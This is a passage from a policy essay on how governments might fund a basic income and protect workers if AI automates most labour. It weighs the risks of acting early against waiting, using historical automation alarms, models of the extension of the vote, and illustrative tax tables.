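When ε is 0.5 and capital earns a third of output, the limit is 50% of output. It falls to about 10% when capital earns 90%, and to 1% when capital earns 99%. A higher tax rate cannot make up for this, because too little wage income is left to tax.

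However, a shrinking share of output can still be a growing amount of money. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from two thirds to a tenth, total pay would still be 50% higher than today. To fund a payment of fixed value, the state needs enough revenue in absolute terms.

The following illustration assumes that taxes take 30% of wages and 15% of all other income, which comes to 25% of output today. It also assumes that wages fall by 64%, as in Korinek and Suh's fast scenario. The figures in the illustration are percentages of today's output.

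| | Today | After two years of 18% growth | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 139 | 1,000 |
| Labour income | 67 | 24 | 24 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 24 | 154 |
| Cost of the basic income | 17 | 17 | 17 |

After two years the economy is 39% larger, but the government collects slightly less than before, so it has no extra money for the basic income. Once the economy has grown tenfold, the government collects six times as much as today and could pay the basic income from about a ninth of its revenue without changing tax rates. Losing wage taxes is therefore mainly a problem in the early years, provided the state can keep taxing other income.

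*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that the concern is overstated because the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. The paper argues that this is unlikely, since displaced workers will probably find other jobs. That is a reasonable forecast for gradual change, but it amounts to predicting that there will be no Singularity. If it is right, there will also be much less need for a basic income.

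Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from wages to consumption. A constant consumption tax falls on everyone who spends, wherever their money came from, and does not discourage saving. It works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. Weinzierl thinks the change would be less disruptive than it sounds, because most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and fairly low rates would be enough in a time of abundance.

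An easy late response depends on people spending a good part of what the richer economy produces. In a later stage that Korinek and Lockwood consider, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. The state then has to tax the AI capital itself, and taxing more now leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. With fast-growing capital and people who care more about steady consumption over time, it is about 11%. Weinzierl has no great difficulty with this as long as people control the machines, since most countries already tax capital. If people don't control them, he doubts that taxation would mean much.

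Capital can also move abroad, but these models omit this because they contain only one economy. A company cannot easily move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one in a country with lower taxes, and it can book profits there even before then. Land cannot move, and consumption is taxed where the customer is, so taxes on land and consumption are safer sources of revenue than a tax on computing power. A small country that depends on its data centres for income has less freedom to tax them than a large one with many customers.

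A late tax does have one advantage. Korinek and Juelfs argue that the winners from a technological change are likely to make gains that nobody expected, and a tax on such gains does no economic damage because no one invested in order to earn them. But a government can surprise investors only once, and if they come to expect a large tax after the transition, they will plan around it.

### Countries that lose work without gaining output

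In the calculation above, the United States both loses jobs and gets richer. But many developing countries sell goods and services made with cheap labour, and AI could take that business without creating much new income there. If a country's output fell as a result, waiting would make protection more expensive as a share of output. After a 20% fall, for example, a basic income that had cost 17% of output would cost 21%.

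Governments can tax winners to compensate losers within their own borders, but Korinek notes that no well-established institutions do this between countries on a large scale. In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs estimated that paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies together earned in 2021. That is about 2.5% of today's US output, and it would be a quarter of a percent if US output grew tenfold. Even after that growth, paying each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people an income equal to the US poverty line would take about two fifths of US output. Living costs are lower in poor countries, so a smaller payment would do a lot of good, but people there would have no vote in the country that paid for it.

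Korinek and Juelfs hope that the companies and countries that gain the most will share their gains through charity and development aid. They point out that a worldwide payment would need registers, payment systems and protection against fraud that do not exist yet, and a way to reach people under autocratic governments.

### Charity and secure claims

In a sufficiently rich world, generosity might be enough to support the poor. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, would let even the poor "live like kings". The arithmetic supports this, since if output rose a thousandfold, the US poverty-line payment would cost less than 0.02% of it, and a few donors could cover that. Astral Codex Ten also considers it fairly likely that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats more heavily than they tax the rich today.

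The usual reply is that being provided for is different from having a secure claim. Someone who lives on charity receives what the donor chooses to give, for as long as the donor chooses. A shareholder or a person with a legal right to a pension can go to court, borrow against future income and plan for old age. Abundance makes it easier to be generous, but donors could still stop giving. Whether those in power would agree to share is a separate question.

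Secure claims are also harder to provide late. A basic income of fixed value takes a smaller share of the economy as it grows, but buying citizens a combined stake of 5% in the country's capital takes 5% of that capital whenever the government does it. Korinek expects the prices of companies that benefit from AI to rise before AGI arrives. Meanwhile, people who already own shares get further ahead of those who don't. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme example in which capital grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income at the start would have $25 million by the end, while someone whose payments began a year later would have missed that growth.

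A payment that rises with the economy falls between the two. Korinek and Juelfs propose a small basic income that grows with the part of national income that does not go to workers. If it were set at 3% of that part, for example, each American would now receive about $940 a year, at a cost of 1% of output. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell to 10% of output, the same rule would pay about $25,000 a year and cost 2.7% of output.

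### Sudden and slow transitions

Abundance is more plausible if the transition is sudden, because output could multiply within 10 to 15 years. After that, a country that shared in the growth could easily afford a basic income. But wages could collapse early in that period, when tax revenue has hardly risen and many families have little to fall back on. Housing and power would also be scarcest then, because building more takes time. A government that can send cash quickly could prevent much of the hardship, though it would have to borrow or find a new tax base.

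In a slow transition, wages and revenue from wage taxes would decline over decades, giving governments time to move to other taxes and workers time to change jobs. Most people would still be earning, so support could go to those who needed it. But output would not multiply within the working lives of the people who lost out. A late response might well succeed because the change was gradual, but greater wealth would help little.

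Neither speed helps a country whose workers lose their income to machines owned elsewhere. It would have to depend on foreign aid, or on having bought a share of those machines while it could still afford one.

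## What acting too early can cost

Many economists think governments should start now because of the drawbacks of responding late. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a four-sentence statement. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that will steer AI towards complementing people.

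The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of the AI model evaluator METR, and Korinek, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Korinek said he would not wait for better evidence because "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." He argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that nobody can improvise new institutions in the middle of the change.

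Within days the list had grown to nearly 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). It included Paul Krugman, who is on the left, and Tyler Cowen, who is on the right and expects no mass unemployment. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) also names OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

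### Two economists who refused to sign

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that the statement contains no policy, so anyone who signs it lends support to whatever the organisers propose later. The only hint of a policy is the word "steer", and Smith thinks steering AI is close to impossible because nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. He adds that employment has barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. The AI that companies are already building may suit workers well, and in that case he thinks the best economic policy is to do nothing. He makes an exception for security threats, where he wants governments to act.

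Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also declined to sign, and published an edited version of the letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) rejects "upstream governance", meaning new rules and institutions for effects that nobody has seen yet. He argues that those effects may be small, existing institutions may cope with them, or the new rules may be bad. In his version, he keeps the call to study the economics of AI but asks leaders to build the ability to respond quickly instead of steering.

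One reader who commented on McAfee's essay doubted that institutions could catch up with a technology that moves faster than they can legislate. Another pointed out that Congress has done nothing about the harm social media does to children after well over a decade, and expected the same if it waited on AI. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Smith's essay, replied to it more mildly. He shares Smith's suspicion of people who want agreement that "we must do something" before they say what, but he might have signed anyway. He thinks the change will probably take thirty years, not ten, and he worries about a fast version of what happened to hand textile workers between 1775 and 1850.

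Much of this disagreement concerns policies that the statement leaves out. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* (2026) notes that one of Brynjolfsson's highest priorities is better data, which neither Smith nor McAfee opposes. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution disagrees more deeply. In a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026, he argued that governments can react to job losses if they occur, and should "wait and see". He also reminded his colleagues that the usual test for a regulation is to identify a market failure and then show that the rule would fix it.

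### Money spent on a danger that does not come

A poverty-line basic income would cost $5.5 trillion a year, but most of that money would only move from taxpayers to recipients. The economy would lose the work and investment that higher taxes discourage, and any work that recipients give up. If each dollar of tax destroyed 30 cents' worth of other activity (an invented figure), the loss would be about $1.65 trillion a year, or 5% of output. Over ten years without a transition, that would add up to about half a year's output. The programme would also relieve a good deal of ordinary poverty, though payments aimed at the poor could do that for less.

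Unnecessary retraining wastes less money but more of workers' time. A bookkeeper might lose two years learning a new trade to escape automation that never reaches bookkeeping. Better statistics cost so little that a false alarm hardly matters.

Governments can also act too early by counting on benefits that AI has not yet delivered. Ryan Bourne, who hosted the Cato podcast, worries that Congress will ignore the public debt in the hope that growth from AI will solve the problem. He points out that if AI mainly lengthened lives, federal spending on the elderly would rise and the budget could get worse.

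### Slower innovation

The critics worry most about policies that hold back the technology. Cochrane's examples are nuclear power, which he says vague fears shut off for a generation, and genetically modified crops, which Europe kept out. He contrasts them with aviation, where people fixed dangers as they found them and no regulator dictated Orville Wright's designs. Nuclear power is a less clear case than he suggests, because rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also led American utilities to cancel reactors. Still, the harm from blocking a technology is easy to overlook, because people rarely miss products they have never had.

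The size of the loss depends on how much AI would have raised growth. Bourne guesses that most economists would call an extra half a percentage point of growth a year a big effect. Delaying that by five years would leave output permanently about 2.5% lower, which is some $800 billion a year for the United States today. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 18%, a five-year delay would leave the economy less than half the size it could have been. People who expect a Singularity therefore have to accept both that the danger is large and that a slowdown would be very expensive.

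Cochrane expects governments to use fears about AI as cover for protecting established businesses, as they did when taxi firms wanted to stop Uber. He suspects AI companies of similar motives. A company that has spent $100 billion on a model would like to keep cheaper rivals out, and a licensing system would help it do so. This is speculation about motives, but the incentive is real and gives governments a reason to check who benefits from any early rule that AI companies support.

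These objections don't apply to early measures that would not stop anyone from building or using AI. Platformer lists several, including wage insurance, better unemployment insurance and help with moving after losing a job, though they may cost too much.

### The wrong remedy and the dispute over steering

An early policy can also address the wrong problem. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* (2026) cites the European Union's data protection law of 2016. Lawmakers meant to protect consumers and by then understood social media and online marketing fairly well, but the law increased market concentration. AI changes faster and people understand it less. The essay warns that politicians may ignore the careful wording of the economists' statement and notice only its urgency. Some politicians already had proposals ready, such as a moratorium on data centres and a tax on tokens, the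 units of text that AI models process.

Cochrane gives the example of a government that fears mass layoffs and makes it harder to fire people. Firms hire less when they cannot easily fire people, so workers who lost their jobs to AI would struggle to find new ones, which is the harm the law was meant to prevent.

The longest argument is over steering the direction of AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that markets will produce too little pro-worker AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills more valuable. They blame the incentives of developers and employers, technology's tendency to continue down its existing path, and an ideology that favours automation. They are optimistic mainly because a machine that assists an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, since the expert can catch them, whereas a machine working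 alone has to be almost flawless.

Acemoglu signed the July statement after helping to revise it, and he sees the industry's pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace people from meaningful work. In an August interview, he said he was "very worried that things won't work out if we don't change things ..." (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), even though he sees little evidence that firms outside software have adopted AI widely. His proposals include support for tools that make workers more effective, new tax rules for wages and capital gains, limits on big technology companies and a stronger voice for workers.

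Acemoglu and colleagues cite electronic health records as evidence that governments can influence technology. About 10% of US hospitals had them when Congress introduced payments and penalties in 2009, and nearly all did within a decade, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026). The example shows that a government can spread a technology it has already chosen, but not that officials can choose well, which Smith doubts. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine, and Smith expects a panel of experts on AI to hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares the aim of more equal incomes but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

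Governments can steer technology without choosing designs, however. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives for training and employment to mandates or bans, so that the market reveals which tools help workers. The US tax code favours spending on machines over spending on workers' skills, and Congress could treat the two equally without predicting anything about AI. Smith's objection is strong against a panel that picks designs but much weaker against a tax change like this.

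The argument for AI as an assistant has another weakness, which matters more for a Singularity. It depends on machines making mistakes that people can catch. As machines get more reliable, employers have less reason to pay those people. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers gain from automation only while some tasks still need them, and after full automation no tool can raise the value of their skills. Steering could help workers during a long period of partial automation. In a sudden transition, it would have to stop firms from automating some work altogether, which would have all the drawbacks of a slowdown.

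### Programmes that outlive their reason

In 1954 Congress began to subsidise American wool, partly because the army needed it for uniforms. The military took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued until the mid-1990s. Farmers had a strong reason to defend the payments, while each taxpayer lost too little to bother opposing them.

A policy against a Singularity could last even longer, because its defenders could always say that the transition was still to come. A basic income would also have hundreds of millions of recipients, whereas the old wool programme paid only sheep and goat farmers. Cochrane sees a related risk that politicians will use AI to justify programmes they wanted anyway. He notes that a recent order on AI by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, includes among its options worker-owned companies and subsidised employment, which he considers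 ideas from the 1930s. Old ideas may still be good, but if so, their supporters should be able to defend them without mentioning AI.

### The record of automation alarms

Cochrane says people have often predicted lasting job losses from new technology and have always been wrong. Three of the best-known American cases only partly support his claim.

In March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They predicted that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way to distribute income. They asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and to spend heavily on education, housing and public transport in the meantime.

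Congress responded by setting up a national commission on automation, which reported in February 1966. The commissioners found that productivity growth had risen from about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to about 3.2% after it. But they blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services, and concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. The fall in unemployment from about 5% in 1964 to under 4% in 1966, after a large tax cut and as spending on the Vietnam War grew, supported their view.

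The commissioners rejected the prediction but endorsed some of the remedies. They recommended a minimum income for families, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and two years of free education after high school. Congress did not adopt the income guarantee. A later version passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. The false alarm cost the country very little because the government paid for a study before spending money on remedies.

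In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score 702. They proposed no large programme and mainly advised low-skilled workers to learn creative and social skills, but campaigners for a basic income often quoted the 47% figure. US payrolls then grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025.

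That growth does not strictly refute the estimate, since Frey and Osborne asked what machines could do, not what employers would do with them. But the estimate was sensitive to method. OECD researchers who looked at the separate tasks within each job in 2016 put the share at high risk at 9%. Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, likewise concluded that such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports a comparison of five current measures of exposure to AI, which still disagree, especially about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

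Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower forecast in 2016. He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. Smith points out that hiring and pay in radiology boomed instead. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Following his advice would have done damage. A medical graduate in the United States needs about five more years to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2021 and taken another five years to restore.

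Other alarms were correct for the workers concerned. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and that job has vanished. Handloom weavers lost their livelihoods to machines, even though the textile industry as a whole employed more people. Cochrane accepts that the weavers lost out but counts the episode as a success because total employment and output grew, a judgment the weavers might not have shared.

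### What false alarms prove about an unprecedented event

Suppose one economist believes that new technology will always create enough new work for people, and another believes this will hold only until machines can do nearly everything. Both would have expected the alarms of 1964, 2013 and 2016 to be false, because the machines of those years could do only a small part of human work. Those false alarms are therefore no reason to prefer one view to the other, and a government would see the same record even in the last year before a Singularity.

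Experts have a poor record of predicting when these changes will happen and which jobs will go first. People have also forecast something like a Singularity before. The historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical knowledge. That applies to sceptics too, who assume that the future will resemble the last two centuries.

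Even an unreliable alarm contains some information. Suppose an official puts the chance of a transition at 10%, and thinks experts would sound the alarm nine times out of ten if it were coming and six times out of ten if it were not. Hearing the alarm should then raise the official's estimate to about 14%. In the earlier example with a loss of 20, this small increase raises the share of the loss that a late response must be able to prevent, for waiting to be the better choice, from 55% to 70%. If experts would sound the alarm just as often either way, the official's estimate should stay at 10%.

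Reassuring forecasts have a poor record too. In 2019 Naudé concluded that neither massive job losses nor a Singularity was imminent. He has been right about jobs so far, but one of his reasons was that progress in AI was slowing, and some people were expecting another "AI winter", a period of low interest and funding. Large language models arrived soon afterwards. Smith calls each panic about AI and jobs so far a false alarm, but also writes that the situation may reverse someday soon and that nobody knows.

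This uncertainty weakens Smith's own case for inaction. If nobody can tell whether a new kind of AI will complement workers, nobody can be confident that the kind companies are now building will. Inaction also has effects, since it keeps the present tax code and incentives for developers. One of Smith's readers on Noahpinion made a similar point about schools, saying that children who pass through before anyone has worked out how to use AI well cannot start again. That reader wanted policies that can be reversed and whose effects are measured along the way.

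Ignorance about the future is a good reason to avoid policies that help only if a particular forecast comes true, such as closing a training programme or having a panel choose which AI to fund. Collecting data and improving unemployment insurance are useful under many forecasts, so ignorance is a poor reason to put them off. Waiting until job losses appear also relies on a forecast that they will come slowly enough, or be easy enough to repair, for a government to catch up.

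## Whether a later government would still act

Waiting also relies on a later government being willing to act. By then the country may be rich enough to support everyone, and officials may know what to do, but the people in power may have no reason to do it. Several arguments support this worry, and they rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Workers may lose their bargaining power

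Rulers and employers have always needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, so those people have had something to withhold. During the Vietnam War, for example, Americans argued that anyone old enough for the draft was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the country lowered its voting age from 21 to 18. If machines do the work and the fighting, and their owners pay most of the taxes, everyone else has much less to bargain with.

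*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives the best-known formal version of this argument. It argues that the rich men who ran Britain in the nineteenth century feared a revolution, so they gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. The rich could have offered payments instead, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote was a more credible offer because it let the poor set taxes even after that.

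An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Average income is 100 a year, but the poor, who make up 80% of the population, earn 50. The highest tax the economy can bear would raise that to 70. A revolution would destroy half of output and leave the poor with 62.5 each. People value income next year 95% as much as income today.

Suppose a revolution is possible in only one year in twenty, and the rich pay only in those years. To the poor, such payments are worth the same as a steady income of 52. They would rather revolt, so the rich have to give them the vote. If a revolution is possible in four years out of five, the payments are worth a steady 66, and the rich can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a full democracy. (In a 2018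 correction with the same title, Acemoglu and Robinson revised the proposition behind this result, but it holds for the numbers used here.)

Automation could remove the threat of revolution. If automated security meant that a revolt would destroy two thirds of output, the poor would get about 42 a year by revolting, less than they already earn. The rich would then not need to offer them payments or votes.

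The British record fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform in 1831, told Parliament after two decades of riots that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Redistribution followed slowly. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure also mattered, especially in winning women the vote, so people with little power to threaten anyone have gained rights before.

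In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies the argument to AI. He points out that even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, but the owner of a fully automated firm needs hardly anyone. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and might undo public education and health care. He also cites research on China, where local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and the systems helped to quell it. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

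If this argument is right, poorer countries have the most to lose. Colonial rule was brutal, but it depended on local labour. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) predicts a move "from exploitation to exclusion", in which rich economies no longer need poor countries' workers, markets or political cooperation.

### What oil states and pensioners suggest

Governments funded by oil are the closest parallel to governments funded by automated production. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning warn of "no representation without taxation", meaning that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. The Gulf monarchies fit this description, giving their citizens generous benefits but little say in who governs. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs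 and benefits, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict. Citizens of an automated economy might likewise continue to receive an income from the state even as they lose political influence.

Norway is the main case against the argument. Huang and Manning describe how its government asserted its rights over North Sea oil in the 1960s. It now taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a fund that supports social programmes, and the country has some of the lowest inequality in the world. Norway is a good example of a democracy handling sudden wealth, but it was already stable and democratic when it found oil. Its citizens also never lost their bargaining power, because most of them still work and pay taxes.

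Pensioners are a better test, because most of them no longer work. Trammell and Ho explain how support for them can last without any threat from the recipients. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, and each of them pays partly because the others would punish a refusal. In principle, the owners of machines could keep one another paying in the same way. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, they paid taxes for decades, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas billionaires don't expect to become unemployed clerks.

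Full automation would not, by itself, take away anyone's vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers fears of human disempowerment by arguing that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks that growth and capable democratic governments may soften the damage. In a country with working elections, then, the loss of bargaining power is not enough to stop redistribution unless someone also weakens the elections or makes them matter less.

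### The winners may block redistribution

Money is the most obvious way to influence a later government. In the United States, the richest 10% own 93% of all shares, according to Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. If the income from those shares multiplied while wages fell, their owners would have far more to spend on politics than anyone else. Carvalho expects them to spend it on lobbying, donations and the media. He also expects that a state short of income tax revenue would have to negotiate new taxes with the AI industry, which would give the industry a say in government spending.

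Carvalho adds that AI companies could make a threat that earlier tycoons could not. Once every business depends on AI, its suppliers could punish opponents by cutting them off or quietly giving them worse service. The threat works only if a few firms control the best models. Carvalho accepts that cheap and widely available AI would remove much of this power, and points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that this might happen.

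Owners of capital could weaken a basic income without abolishing it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect them to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. If payments grew by 10% a year and output by 18%, the recipients' share of output would halve in ten years. Each payment would be 2.6 times as large by then, so recipients might not notice they were falling behind.

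Huang and Manning cite the robber barons, the American tycoons of the late nineteenth century, as people who used concentrated power to rewrite the rules. But the barons also lost some important fights. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the states ratified a federal income tax in 1913, and Congress raised the top rate from 7% to 77% by 1918. The steepest increases came during the First World War, when the government needed millions of soldiers, so this history also supports the bargaining-power argument. Britain's landowners dominated Parliament when the Industrial Revolution began, but they too lost most of their power over the next century and a half.

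Rich people also disagree with one another. A supermarket chain needs customers with money to spend, even if the owner of a data centre does not. Carvalho replies that, with good enough robots, a family could use its car factory to make household robots and produce its own food and clothing. It would then need no customers, and the state would have no sales to tax. That is a distant possibility. In the early years of a transition, wealthy interests seem more likely to shrink and delay redistribution than to prevent it, but even a delay of a few years would hurt people who had lost their wages.

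### People may agree more easily before they know who will win

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Carvalho thinks nobody behind the veil would choose a world with a tiny, secure elite and a destitute majority. He therefore wants governments to act "before we know where the chips will fall".

Suppose ten people face a transition that will leave one of them, chosen at random, with an income of 910 and the rest with 10 each. Someone who values every doubling of income equally would accept a guaranteed income of 16 instead of this gamble. All ten would therefore agree in advance to share equally, which would give each of them 100. Once the winner is known, sharing would cost that person 810.

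However, the other nine would still gain from sharing, and in a democracy they could outvote the winner. Knowing who won is a problem only if the winner can block the vote or move the money abroad. The insurance argument therefore adds little for someone who has already rejected the argument about wealth and influence.

People also know more about their prospects than the ten in the example. Founders and large shareholders of AI companies can already guess that they will do well. Many workers may underestimate their own risk. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. People who think that only others will lose their jobs have little reason to buy insurance.

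Uncertainty is greater among the AI companies, because nobody knows which of them will be most successful. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, companies would promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became too large a share of the economy. Such a promise costs little while large profits are unlikely. Huang and Manning doubt that companies would keep it, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

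### Politicians may do nothing until there is a backlash

A politician who prepares for a transition bears the burden now, while the benefits may come several elections later or never. Waiting until voters are angry is often safer. Britain's second major extension of the vote followed this pattern. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. A sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park in 1866 changed that. A historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson writes that the agitation persuaded ministers to pass "any Reform Bill" with as little delay as possible. The 1867 Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

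Parliament passed that law in a hurry, but the new voters kept the vote. The United States created Social Security in 1935, during the Depression, and it is still the country's largest social programme. Crises can produce good, lasting laws. Governments have also responded to crises with repression. When English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

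The backlash might also come before the transition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which people passively accept their loss of power to AI. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect a technological Singularity, whether or not one arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise set off strikes, sabotage or a political movement strong enough to halt AI development, in which case predicting a Singularity would have helped prevent it.

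Jedlička's argument also makes the loss of bargaining power look less inevitable. Many of the first people to lose work to AI may be skilled professionals, who are relatively well placed to organise. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, while studios still needed them, and demanded limits on AI. A strike is a much stronger threat before automation than after, so workers who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to use it early.

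A government that waits for wages to fall could therefore face a crisis while wages are still rising. Early protection might calm people, since workers with a secure income have less reason to panic. But a large emergency programme could convince them that the government expects the worst. Modest, routine measures, such as better unemployment insurance, carry less of this risk.

Acting early is also politically difficult. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* argues that abundance will not lead to a basic income without broad political support, and notes that in 2025 Congress was considering deep cuts to the existing safety net. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, too, the rich concede nothing in quiet years. Supporters of early action have to explain why a government would act before anyone forces it to.

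### Later governments can repeal early laws

The most serious objection to acting early on political grounds is that a later government could abolish a basic income passed today. If people whose labour has no value cannot make a government support them, they could not stop that government from doing so. The more convincing this bargaining-power argument is, the less anyone should rely on an early law.

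Acemoglu and Robinson's model avoids the problem by assuming that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, though their own historical account includes an exception. French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, calls the general difficulty a commitment problem. Bad institutions often survive because rulers and citizens cannot trust each other's promises, even when both could gain from a change.

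An early law still has some advantages. Opponents can stop a new programme by delaying it, but to end an existing one they have to win a vote over the opposition of millions of people who already receive money from it. America's wool subsidies lasted for decades with the support of a much smaller group. A constitutional guarantee is even harder to remove. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. These protections all depend on working elections and courts.

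The earlier numerical example can include both political risks. The transition again has a 10% chance of happening, the policy costs 1 and the potential loss is 20. A late response prevents 80% of the loss, but only if a later government agrees to it. An early law prevents the whole loss unless a later government repeals it, in which case it prevents none.

| Chance that a later government acts | Expected cost of waiting | Acting early is better if the law's chance of surviving is above |
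|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | never better |
| 75% | 0.88 | never better |
| 50% | 1.25 | 88% |
| 25% | 1.63 | 69% |
| 0% | 2.00 | 50% |

Even someone who is sure that a later government would do nothing should pay for an early law only if it has a better than even chance of surviving. A government that would refuse to help is also more likely to repeal existing help, so the case for acting early depends on how much harder it is to repeal a law than to block one. A cheaper law can be worth passing with a lower chance of surviving. If the policy cost a tenth as much and a later government had a 50% chance of acting, an early law would need only a 45% chance of surviving.

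### Cash, public funds and personal shares

An early measure is safer if it gives citizens some power of their own. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* divides current American proposals into those that would tax AI wealth and redistribute the income, and those that would spread ownership from the start.

In Growiec and colleagues' model of a fully automated economy, taxing income from capital at 50% and sharing the money equally would reduce inequality exactly as much as sharing out half the capital itself. But under the tax, a small group would still own the machines, so it would have the means and the motive to evade the tax, move its capital abroad or lobby for a lower rate.

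Trammell and Ho's ranking of these policies depends on who can vote on how a company is run and who collects its dividends. If people receive cash, they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A public fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder, and the fund keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. With personal shares, citizens vote and collect dividends themselves.

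| | Who controls the capital | How citizens could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates | A government cuts the payments or lets them lag behind growth |
| Public fund | The state, as a shareholder | Ministers spend the fund or use its votes for their own ends |
| Personal shares | Citizens, as shareholders | Citizens sell, companies dilute their shares, or the state seizes them |

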